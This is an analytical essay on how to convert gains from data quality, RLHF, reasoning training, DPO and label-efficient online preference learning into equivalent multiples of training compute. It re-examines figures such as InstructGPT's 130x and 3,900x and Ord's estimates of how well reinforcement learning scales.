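Filtering is unlikely to become useless soon. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would not beat training on one standard filtered version until compute reached about 10³⁰ FLOP. Forethought puts current training runs at roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated their estimate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

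Whether data or scale explains more also depends on what researchers measure. The older 22,000× estimate is based on how well models predict standard sets of text. Training on exam-style questions helps little with that, but it helps much more with benchmark scores. Data aimed at benchmarks may therefore explain a good part of the faster rates researchers find with benchmarks, but much less of the 22,000× estimate. Such data also makes the comparison with hardware less apt, because the gain is concentrated on the tasks developers chose to prepare for. Millidge expects, for example, that Llama 2 would still beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008.

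Epoch AI concludes that better data and methods that depend on scale both contributed to the measured gains, and that neither fully explains them. Some studies find rapid progress even after trying to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on the output of larger models, which counts against data as the whole explanation. But models also improved in the year before Epoch AI's February 2026 article without much growth in training compute, which better data can explain and methods that depend on scale cannot.

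Developers cannot repeat all of these gains. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same Common Crawl, and selecting from a fixed stock can improve the data only so much. Expert answers and reinforcement learning tasks add new material, but developers have to pay people to produce them. The usual cost identity, spending on chips multiplied by FLOP per dollar, omits that expense.

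## How much larger a model RLHF is worth

Studies of better data and better designs provide little evidence about human feedback. The usual figure for RLHF comes from OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT experiment, in which people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a personal note from the time, described this as "equal performance with ~100x fewer parameters". The experiment supports that claim for human preference but contradicts it for several other kinds of performance.

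### The InstructGPT experiment

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors, who had passed a screening test, to write example answers and rank the models' outputs. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Nearly half asked for a piece of writing, and only a small share were the classification or question-answering tasks common in academic benchmarks. To evaluate the models, the contractors judged answers to prompts from customers whose prompts were not used in training.

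They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time.

GPT-3 does better if a few worked examples come before the instruction. Two of the researchers each spent an hour competing to find the best prefix of this kind. The large InstructGPT won 71% of the time against GPT-3 with the winning prefix, down from 85% against GPT-3 without one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these win rates correspond to leads of 0.90 and 1.73 points, so the prefix closed about half the gap without any training. The small InstructGPT still beat the large GPT-3 when GPT-3 had the prefix.

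Several checks suggest that the preference was genuine. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The results also changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, although those prompts should have favoured GPT-3. Fine-tuning on other instructions did not produce the same gain. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the large GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections of public language tasks, FLAN and T0, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

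On public benchmarks the picture is mixed:

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers (%) | 19.3 | 25.1 | 28.5 | 68.9 |
| Summaries, overlap with a reference (0 to 1) | 0.182 | 0.196 | 0.214 | 0.220 |
| Sentiment of film reviews, no examples (%) | 59.2 | 89.8 | 81.2 | 90.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews, 15 examples (%) | 84.2 | 94.4 | 83.8 | 93.8 |
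| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (%) | 54.9 | 78.1 | 55.2 | 80.7 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage, no examples (0 to 100) | 17.7 | 27.5 | 14.7 | 15.2 |

The small InstructGPT beats the large GPT-3 in the first two rows and loses to it in the other four. On DROP, even the large InstructGPT scores below the small GPT-3. If beating a model 130 times as large counts as a gain of more than 130x in model size, this result counts as a loss of more than 130x. The loss is much smaller with a few examples in the prompt, where the large InstructGPT does about as well as a 50-billion-parameter GPT-3 would, based on interpolation between the sizes OpenAI tested.

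The losses would have been worse if Ouyang and colleagues had not also kept training the model on some of GPT-3's original training text during reinforcement learning. The extra training recovered most of the lost ability on these benchmarks and hardly affected the contractors' preferences.

The slogan about 100 times fewer parameters fails badly on a task from *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), which tested whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence when told to. The large GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, the large InstructGPT 35.6%, and an InstructGPT with about 1.3 billion parameters 2.5%.

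### Where the factor of 130 comes from

All the GPT-3 models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their training compute is proportional to their size. The largest is 175 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 135 times the size of the smallest, which Davidson and colleagues round to 130. If the smallest model with RLHF beats the largest without it, the compute-equivalent gain is more than 130.

This is a lower bound, and its size depends on which models OpenAI had trained. If the largest GPT-3 model had had 17.5 billion parameters, the same result would have given "more than 13". Their method also uses the highest gain among all pairs of models on a benchmark, unless there is a specific reason to reject that pair.

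They find a gain of more than 130 on three public benchmarks, but all three are weak evidence. One is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The gain there depends on requiring answers to be informative as well as true. When answers only had to be true, the small InstructGPT scored 29.7%, slightly worse than the 31.2% of a GPT-3 of the same size. The other two benchmarks test summaries, one of news articles and the other of Reddit posts, yet their published scores are identical to three decimal places for all twelve models. One row is probably a copy of the other, which would leave only one result. GPT-3 also barely improved with size on these tests, so matching a modest improvement with a larger model would appear to take an enormous amount of compute.

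HellaSwag gives a better idea of the gain on a task where size does help. GPT-3 scored 67.3% with 6 billion parameters and 78.1% with 175 billion, and the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT scored 69.0%. If accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, the gain is

(175 ÷ 6)^((69.0 − 67.3) ÷ (78.1 − 67.3)) ≈ 1.7

The same calculation gives almost exactly 1 for the smallest model and, with some extrapolation, about 2.3 for the largest. The gain measured for the same models in the same experiment is therefore more than 130 or less than 3, depending on the test.

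### Where the factor of 3,900 comes from

Davidson and colleagues got their estimate of more than 3,900 for following instructions by multiplying two gains, both estimated from the contractors' preferences. Fine-tuning on human-written answers improved on GPT-3 with the prefix by more than a 30-fold increase in size would have. Reinforcement learning then improved on the fine-tuned model by more than a 130-fold increase would have. Only the factor of 130 comes from training on people's choices between answers.

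No pair of models in the experiment could have shown a gain of 3,900, since the largest was only 135 times the size of the smallest. Taken literally, the figure means that the small InstructGPT would beat a GPT-3 with 1.3 billion × 3,900 ≈ 5 trillion parameters. Nobody trained such a model. The calculation goes through two steps:

1. The small InstructGPT does better than a fine-tuned model with about 175 billion parameters.
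2. That fine-tuned model does better than a GPT-3 with the prefix and 30 times as many parameters.

The experiment supports the first step. The evidence for the second comes from smaller models, and nobody knows whether the factor of 30 still holds at 5 trillion parameters. If the benefit of fine-tuning shrinks as models grow, 3,900 could be too high, even though it is the product of two lower bounds.

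The prefix gives another reason for doubt. By the same method, adding it to GPT-3 was worth more than a 130-fold increase in size. Including that factor would raise the total to 130 × 30 × 130, or more than 500,000. But this short piece of text, which two researchers found in an hour each, is worth a 130-fold increase only for getting GPT-3 to answer in the form the contractors wanted, which larger versions were not much better at doing unprompted. Few people would accept that it is worth 130 times the training compute in general.

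Davidson and colleagues call the preference measure overly optimistic because the reinforcement learning trained the model to maximise it. The objection is fair, since a hardware improvement has no such advantage on the measure a developer chooses. However, the training goal and the final evaluation did not match perfectly. OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

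### What the gain cost

The same paper puts the compute for InstructGPT's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at about 0.31% of pre-training. The figures that OpenAI published are higher. The large model needed 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total compute) for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, while pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640. That makes

(4.9 + 60) ÷ 3,640 ≈ 1.8%

Most of the difference probably comes from the extra training on GPT-3's pre-training text, which the lower estimate leaves out. The reinforcement learning stage had 256,000 episodes, each of one prompt and one answer, and OpenAI mixed in eight times as many pieces of the pre-training text. If each piece was 2,048 tokens long, the most that GPT-3 could process at once, they add up to 4.2 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the 300 billion used in pre-training.

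Even at 1.8%, RLHF was well worth the compute for anyone who wanted GPT-3 to follow instructions. For a developer who wants only the smallest model, including the reward model's pre-training lowers the bound from 135 to about 24. But RLHF does not increase the compute needed to run a model, and a 1.3-billion-parameter model needs less than a hundredth as much compute per token as a 175-billion-parameter one.

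### An earlier test with summaries

OpenAI had found a similar effect two years before, on a single task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They first fine-tuned the models on summaries that the posts' authors had written, then applied RLHF using about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries.

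People preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter model with human feedback to the original authors' summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, fine-tuned without human feedback, the figure was 43%. This is a fairer comparison than one with plain GPT-3, because both models had already learned the task and the larger one did not need a clever prompt. If training compute is proportional to size, human feedback was worth more than a tenfold increase in compute. Like the 130, this factor is the ratio between the sizes of two models that OpenAI had, so the true gain could be much larger.

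Part of the advantage came from length, since human feedback had led the models to write longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that length explained about a third of the gap between 6.7-billion-parameter models trained with and without human feedback. Taking a third off the 18-point gap above would leave the small model at about 55%, still well ahead of the larger one.

The improvement also carried over to news articles. Without training on news summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter model with human feedback nearly matched a model fine-tuned on them when the summaries were of similar length. This counts against the idea that RLHF only teaches a model to please its labelers on familiar prompts, but summarising news is close to summarising Reddit posts.

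### Small models lose ability and large ones gain it

Researchers call a loss of ability caused by this kind of training an "alignment tax". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) measured it on Anthropic models of many sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, using average accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, language and common sense.

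Small models scored much worse after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and the same when it contained some, though their scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, did not rise. RLHF on ordinary conversations also made models trained on code better at programming, which Bai and colleagues attribute to the models following instructions better.

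A compute-equivalent gain calculated from these averages would be below 1 for a small model and above 1 for a large one. Someone who tested RLHF only on small models would conclude that it wastes compute, and Bai and colleagues warn against extrapolating from small models. They suspect the difference arises because larger models learn more effectively from fine-tuning and forget less of their earlier training.

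OpenAI's results show the same difference between prompts with and without examples. Without examples, RLHF raised the small GPT-3's accuracy on film reviews from 59.2% to 81.2%. With 15 examples in the prompt, the small GPT-3 reached 84.2% and the small InstructGPT 83.8%. The base model could already do the task, and RLHF mainly removed the need to show it what the task was. More pre-training compute, by contrast, improved the scores with examples too.

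### "Unhobbling"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, built a forecast around this distinction. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he divides AI progress into three parts. The first two are training compute and algorithmic efficiency (methods that produce a better base model for the same compute). He estimates that each grows by about half an order of magnitude, or a factor of 3.2, a year. He calls the third part "unhobbling", meaning changes that let people use abilities a base model has but does not readily show. His first example is RLHF, followed by step-by-step reasoning, tools and longer inputs.

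He cites InstructGPT as showing that, as measured by human raters' preferences, a small model with RLHF was equivalent to one more than 100 times as large. He does not include this factor of 100 in his estimate that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and lists unhobbling gains such as RLHF separately. Counting RLHF as two more orders of magnitude would have raised the range to between 6.5 and 8.

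Keeping RLHF separate avoids projecting a one-off gain into later years, but it leaves the forecast with no measure of how much unhobbling matters. Aschenbrenner concedes that unhobbling gains are hard to put on the same scale as compute, but he still judges them roughly as large as the growth in compute and in algorithmic efficiency, which requires some common scale.

Some of his evidence does not rely on the conversion. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, ran versions of GPT-4 as agents on a set of tasks. The base model completed 5% of them, the version OpenAI released completed 20%, and later versions with better post-training, tools and supporting software completed nearly 40%. All the versions used the same base model, so none of the improvement came from more pre-training. The figures do not show how much of the improvement came from human feedback.

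### Reasoning models

The next large gain in post-training came from teaching models to reason at length before answering, mostly by rewarding answers that a program can check. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the size of this gain in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve relating benchmark scores to pre-training compute for OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to compare o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with GPT-4o, which o1 was probably built from.

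On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9. Across maths and science tests and several pairs of models, including two from Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. This is an estimate of the gain itself, whereas the 130 for InstructGPT is a bound. It is also a gain on top of RLHF, which GPT-4o already had.

The estimate has several weaknesses. Outsiders do not know for certain which base model each reasoning model came from, and the curve has few data points. The curve also mixes the effect of compute with that of better pre-training methods, which could make the gain look smaller than it was. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked, and OpenAI reportedly found little benefit in personal writing, the sort of task that RLHF suits.

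Reasoning models differ from InstructGPT most in how much they cost to run. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplied this by a further 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many tokens per answer. A conventional model with ten times the training compute, divided evenly between model size and training text, would have about 3.2 times as many parameters and cost proportionally more per token. The reasoning model is far cheaper to train than its conventional equivalent, but it can cost 6 to 19 times as much to run.

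Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain to the training and half to the longer thinking. The training alone was therefore worth a factor of only about 3.2, which is half of a factor of 10 on a logarithmic scale. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used the same Anthropic data and concluded that the longer thinking accounted for most of the gain.

Later estimates disagree about how much this kind of training can improve a model. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord compared two graphs that OpenAI published for o1. Letting the model think 100 times as long raised its score on a maths competition from about 20% to 80%. Giving it 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%, and at that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. Earlier studies had found that 100 times as much training compute helps roughly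 as much as 1,000 times as much thinking. Combining these results, Ord estimates that matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

The first reasoning models nevertheless needed little extra compute, because reinforcement learning had used so little before. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. Once the two stages are the same size, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. An early gain of 10 for almost no extra compute is therefore a poor guide to how much compute the next one will take.

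Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes of the original graphs, and better reinforcement learning algorithms can change the slope. In one much smaller comparison, performance improved more than twice as fast with compute under a newer algorithm as under an older one. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of running a model of fixed capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in running costs would disappear in a year and a half to two years.

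Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. This supports the view that the gain was large, but the speed-up may be smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

### What kind of number each one is

These figures look alike because all of them are multiples of compute, but researchers obtained them in different ways:

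| Gain | Source of the figure | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| over 130× | Small InstructGPT against the largest GPT-3, by human preference | Lower bound, set by the largest model available |
| over 3,900× | Two gains multiplied, for following instructions | Extrapolation to a model that nobody trained |
| over 10× | Small summariser against a fine-tuned model ten times its size | Lower bound for one task |
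| about 1× to 2.3× | InstructGPT against GPT-3 on HellaSwag | Estimate from three model sizes |
| about 10× | Reasoning models against their likely predecessors | Estimate from a fitted curve, with a range of 1× to 100× and much higher running costs |

Ouyang and colleagues concluded only that, for its customers' tasks, OpenAI would get more from spending on RLHF than from training a larger model. A lower bound is enough to support that conclusion, but calculating effective compute requires a best estimate on a measure that also changes with more compute. The only such estimate here for RLHF itself is the one from HellaSwag.

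## How RLHF itself has become more efficient

InstructGPT's factor of 130 does not show whether RLHF has improved since 2022. An improvement can reduce the number of human judgements a developer has to buy, the amount of compute used for training, or the engineering time needed to make the process work. Some better methods reduce one of these but increase another. Faster chips reduce only the cost of compute.

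### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) mainly saves engineering effort. It skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning stage of classic RLHF, and trains the language model directly on people's choices.

It relies on a property of the RLHF objective with the drift penalty. For any reward r, the model that maximises the objective is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

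where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × [log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

Z is hard to calculate, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−β × (d(A) − d(B)))]

The term d(y) is the bracketed term in the previous formula, which is how much the log-probability of answer y has changed since training began. If β is 0.1, and the model has become ten times as likely to write A and a tenth as likely to write B, the formula gives A a 61% chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the language model until these probabilities fit people's choices.

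*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO and reported that it performed as well as or better than existing RLHF algorithms with almost no tuning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that DPO makes training more stable.

DPO reduces FLOP less than it reduces effort. If the reward model is the same size as the language model and all answers are equally long, each human comparison takes DPO about 16 FLOP per parameter for each token of answer length: 12 to train on the two answers and 4 to calculate their probabilities under the starting model. A simple version of the classic process takes 24: 12 to train the reward model and 12 to write, score and learn from one new answer. DPO therefore saves about a third of the FLOP. It saves a larger share of chip time because it avoids writing answers during training, the step in which memory bandwidth limits chip speed.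 It does not reduce the number of human comparisons needed.

### Why fresh answers help

DPO usually trains offline, on a fixed set of answers that an earlier model wrote. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this hurts performance by comparing it with online training, in which the current model keeps writing new answers. Both methods used the same loss function and started from the same human preference labels. In the online version, a preference model trained on those labels judged the new answers, so the developer needed no additional human labels.

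Online training did better on all four datasets, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat. It won more comparisons for the same amount of drift from the starting model, and its best result was higher, even though Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online.

One plausible reason is that a fixed dataset becomes less relevant as the model improves. A comparison of two mediocre answers is of little use to a model that no longer writes either of them. Asghari and colleagues give a similar explanation and add that a fixed dataset covers fewer kinds of answer. Tang and colleagues found that neither coverage alone nor the quality of the answers in the dataset could convincingly explain the gap, and that larger models did not close it. Models trained offline became better at identifying which of two answers people prefer,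 yet wrote worse answers.

The comparison holds drift constant but not compute, and online training uses more compute because it involves generating and judging new answers. A developer who chooses online training over DPO therefore gives up some of DPO's savings in compute and engineering to get better results from the same labels.

### Matching 200,000 labels with 20,000

Asghari and colleagues went further and collected new labels on the current model's answers throughout training. They started with a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that had already had supervised fine-tuning, and trained it on 200,000 prompts on subjects from writing to maths. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback supplied the labels in place of human raters.

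Their offline baseline collects all the choices on answers from the starting model, trains a reward model on them, and then trains the language model. The most efficient of their methods works in rounds of 64 prompts:

1. The current language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs.
2. The reward model has 100 small additional networks, each of which gives its own estimate of which answer in a pair the rater will choose. The method selects the pair for which these estimates vary most.
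3. The simulated rater chooses between the two answers, and the reward model learns from the choice.
4. The language model learns from the reward model's scores, on these prompts and on 64 others for which it writes 16 answers each without asking the rater.

The second step avoids wasting labels. For one prompt, the task was to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the most variation was "positive" and "Neutral.", while the pair with the least was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The reward model would learn almost nothing from a choice between the last two.

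Earlier online methods tended to collapse after some number of rounds, with the win rate dropping sharply. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with what they call an affirmative nudge, a small positive number ε in the signal that tells the language model how strongly to reinforce an answer:

signal = P(this answer preferred to the other) − 0.5 + ε

Suppose the reward model gives one answer a 70% chance of being preferred. Without the nudge, the signals for the two answers are +0.2 and −0.2. With an ε of 0.01, they are +0.21 and −0.19, so training pushes up the better answer slightly more than it pushes down the worse one. The two alternatives, lowering the learning rate and going back to a version of the model from before the collapse, both gave worse results.

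The method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that the offline baseline reached with 200,000. Earlier work on choosing informative comparisons had reported gains of 2 to 5 times. Asghari and colleagues also tried online training without a reward model, as in DPO, but it was not competitive. The method therefore needs a reward model to save labels, even though DPO removes it to save engineering effort.

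The result is less certain for real people because the simulated rater both supplied the training labels and judged the final win rates. Its choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, as the reward model assumes, whereas people may be inconsistent in ways the formula does not allow for.

A real project would also have to organise its raters differently. At 64 choices a round, 20,000 choices take about 310 rounds, and in the simplest arrangement training pauses each time while the raters work. If a round of rating takes five minutes, the pauses add up to 26 hours. With a fixed dataset, people can do all the labelling before training starts.

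*Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* gives a theoretical reason to expect further savings. It shows that, for earlier online methods, the number of labels that guarantees a good result grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, and it introduces a method for which that number grows only polynomially. A large range is a problem because one-sided choices carry little information. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people choose the better answer 99.3% of the time when its reward is 5 points higher and 99.995% of the time when it is 10 points higher, so it takes a great many comparisons to tell the two gaps apart. Such one-sided choices are common when a question has an objectively correct answer.

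### How a tenfold gain becomes a thousandfold one

Asghari and colleagues project that their method with 1 million labels would match offline RLHF with 1 billion, a gain of 1,000 times. They fitted the same type of curve to the win rates of both methods:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n ÷ a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants for each method. When n equals a, the model wins half its comparisons with the starting model. Each further doubling of n reduces the share it loses by the same proportion, which b determines.

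To find the gain, let a₁ and b₁ be the constants for the efficient method, and a₀ and b₀ those for the offline one. The number of labels m that the offline method needs to match n labels with the efficient method is

m = a₀ × (n ÷ a₁)^(b₁ ÷ b₀)

The gain, m ÷ n, is therefore proportional to n^(b₁ ÷ b₀ − 1). If the two exponents were equal, the gain would be the same for any number of labels. If b₁ is larger, the gain grows with the number of labels, just as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute.

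The two published gains show roughly how different the exponents must be. Going from 20,000 labels to 1 million is a 50-fold increase, over which the gain rises 100-fold, so b₁ is about 2.2 times b₀. The curves then imply:

| Labels with the efficient method | Offline labels needed to match | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 10× |
| 100,000 | 6.6 million | 66× |
| 200,000 | 30 million | 150× |
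| 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 1,000× |

Only the first row is based on measurements of both methods. The last row extends the offline curve from 200,000 labels to 1 billion, a factor of 5,000, so small errors in the exponents can change the result a lot. Assuming a gain of exactly 10 at 20,000 labels, the gain at 1 million labels is about 460 if the true b₀ is 10% higher than the fitted value, and about 2,600 if it is 10% lower.

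The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If offline RLHF levels off at, say, an 80% win rate, no number of labels would let it match a method that exceeds 80%, and the gain has no finite value.

### Labels saved and compute spent

The efficient method uses extra compute to get more out of each label. For every label it collects, it generates 32 answers, 16 of them to prompts the rater never sees. The offline method generates four, two for the rater and two for training the language model, so the efficient method generates eight times as many answers per label.

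For a fixed win rate, the two methods are closer in the total number of answers they generate. The efficient method generates 640,000 answers for 20,000 labels, and the offline method generates 800,000 for 200,000 labels. At the one point where the experiment measured the gain, saving labels may not have required generating more answers.

For a model of this size, the labels would probably cost far more than the compute. If a rater takes two minutes over each choice and earns $20 an hour, the offline method's 200,000 labels cost about $133,000 and the efficient method's 20,000 cost about $13,300. If answers average 500 tokens, and the chips rent for $2 an hour and run at 5% of a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, generating all the answers costs less than $100 with either method. A chip with twice the FLOP per dollar would therefore save the developer about $40, while the efficient method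 saves about $120,000. Compute makes up more of the total cost for larger models and longer answers, so a tenfold gain in label efficiency can be worth much more or much less than a tenfold gain in FLOP per dollar.

### When more data brings little

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF benefits little from more data. For *Does RLHF Scale?*, they trained more than 20 models with between 9 and 200 billion parameters and collected over 200,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning stage. The reward kept rising throughout training, but the language model's scores on maths and programming tests rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

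Additional compute also had limited effects. The starting model, with 9 billion parameters, averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks. RLHF raised this to 52.3 with four answers per prompt and to 53.0 with sixteen, which took about four times as much compute in this stage. A larger reward model was a better use of compute. Increasing its size from 9 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the average to 53.5 with only four answers per prompt. However, the smaller reward model gave better results on a test of general conversation in Chinese.

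Larger language models gained less from RLHF. With the reward model fixed at 32 billion parameters, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for a language model with 9 billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. Anthropic's earlier experiments had found that RLHF hurt small models and helped larger ones, but those models were smaller, and the tests covered different abilities.

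*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that more data can even make a model worse. Overall performance fell when the researchers raised the share of newly collected prompts from 10% to 20% or 50%. They conclude that good training prompts are scarce.

Asghari and colleagues cite Hou and colleagues' results as disappointing, and their own findings seem to contradict them because the two experiments varied different things. Hou and colleagues gave the language model more prompts but kept the reward model the same, so they added no new information about what people want. Asghari and colleagues collected a new choice with each prompt, which improved the reward model along with the language model. When Hou and colleagues did give the reward model more data, it became better at picking correct maths solutions, and new questions helped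 more than additional solutions to the same questions.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. A model can keep winning more comparisons by giving answers that are clearer or closer to what the rater likes, without solving more maths problems. Hou and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that more prompts won't make up for a fixed reward model, but weak evidence about the value of more human choices.

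### Reaching a ceiling sooner and raising it

If performance levels off, a better method can help in two ways: it can reach the same level with less compute, or it can reach a higher level. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated the two effects in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained on maths problems with checkable answers, so their results concern the reinforcement learning stage and not the collection of human feedback. They describe each training run with the curve

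R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ [1 + (M ÷ C)^B]

R is the success rate on held-out problems, R₀ is its starting value, and C is compute, measured in GPU-hours. A is the ceiling that R approaches, M is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

An invented example shows how the two kinds of improvement differ. The original method starts at 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.60, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and a B of 2. One new method halves the midpoint to 1,000 GPU-hours. Another raises the ceiling to 0.70 but also raises the midpoint to 8,000 GPU-hours.

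| Method | 2,000 GPU-hours | 8,000 GPU-hours | 32,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Half the midpoint | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Higher ceiling, later midpoint | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Halving the midpoint has the same effect as using a chip that does twice as much work per hour, because M and C appear in the formula only as a ratio. The multiplier is 2 at every scale, but by 32,000 GPU-hours both changes have almost no effect.

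The method with the higher ceiling looks worst in a small experiment and best in a large one. It also has no multiplier once its score passes 0.60, because the original method can't reach 0.68 with any amount of compute. The third step of the four-step procedure for calculating a compute-equivalent gain would therefore have no answer.

The compute multiplier from a change in B depends on how much compute is used. In one of Khatri and colleagues' comparisons, replacing an older loss function (the quantity that training minimises) with a newer one raised B from 1.77 to 2.01. If the midpoint were the same for both, the newer one would give a compute multiplier of 1.37 at ten times the midpoint but would perform slightly worse below the midpoint.

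### Which changes did which

Khatri and colleagues started from a common recipe and tested changes one at a time on a model with 8 billion parameters. The two changes that raised the ceiling substantially were the newer loss function and the use of more precise, 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer. The second raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The chips that write answers and the chips that update the model run different software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same token. The extra precision reduces this mismatch, although the usual hardware trend is towards shorter numbers.

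Asynchronous training mainly increased speed. Part of that gain is higher utilisation, which would not show up in a count of FLOP.

Whether a change raises the ceiling or only saves time turned out to depend on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL, then reversed the choices one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Almost all the versions had ceilings within 0.02 of one another, about the difference between identical runs, and differed mainly in speed. Even the extra precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped a larger one. As with the improvements to the Transformer, gains measured separately overlap.

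Developers can also raise the ceiling by using more compute in a different way:

| Run | Midpoint, GPU-hours | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8-billion-parameter model | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 0.710 |

Longer answers and larger batches slowed progress at first. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, though it had needed more pre-training. Faster chips make these more compute-intensive recipes practical, but they do not raise the maximum performance a given recipe can reach.

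Some changes mostly saved engineering effort. The older loss function has a setting that limits how far each update can go, and the wrong value lowers the best performance that training can reach. Khatri and colleagues tried values of 4, 5 and 8 for the setting in the newer loss function and found no significant difference, so a developer needs fewer trial runs to find a value that works.

Predicting a long run from a short one also saves trial runs. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. A power law fitted to the same data wrongly predicted an eventual success rate of 100%, when the run was levelling off near 65%. The 1,000-fold projection for label efficiency also relies on a power law that ends at 100%, which is a reason to doubt it, although it concerns win rates and labels instead of maths scores and compute.

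### Does reinforcement learning scale badly?

Ord estimates that a million times as much reinforcement learning matches 100 times as much pre-training. A million is 100³, so by this estimate, reinforcement learning compute has to grow by the cube of the increase in pre-training compute to produce the same gain. He checked the trend against OpenAI's results for o3, the successor to o1. Over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, the score on a maths competition rose from about 26% to 88%, roughly the rate he had inferred from o1.

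His explanation is that reinforcement learning provides very little information. A model learns something from every token in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it may generate thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. In the LessWrong discussion of his essay, *How well does RL scale?*, a commenter pointed out a gap in this reasoning. If reinforcement learning needed 10,000 times as much compute at every level of performance, its curve would shift to the right but keep the same slope. The slope changes only if the information per FLOP falls as training continues.

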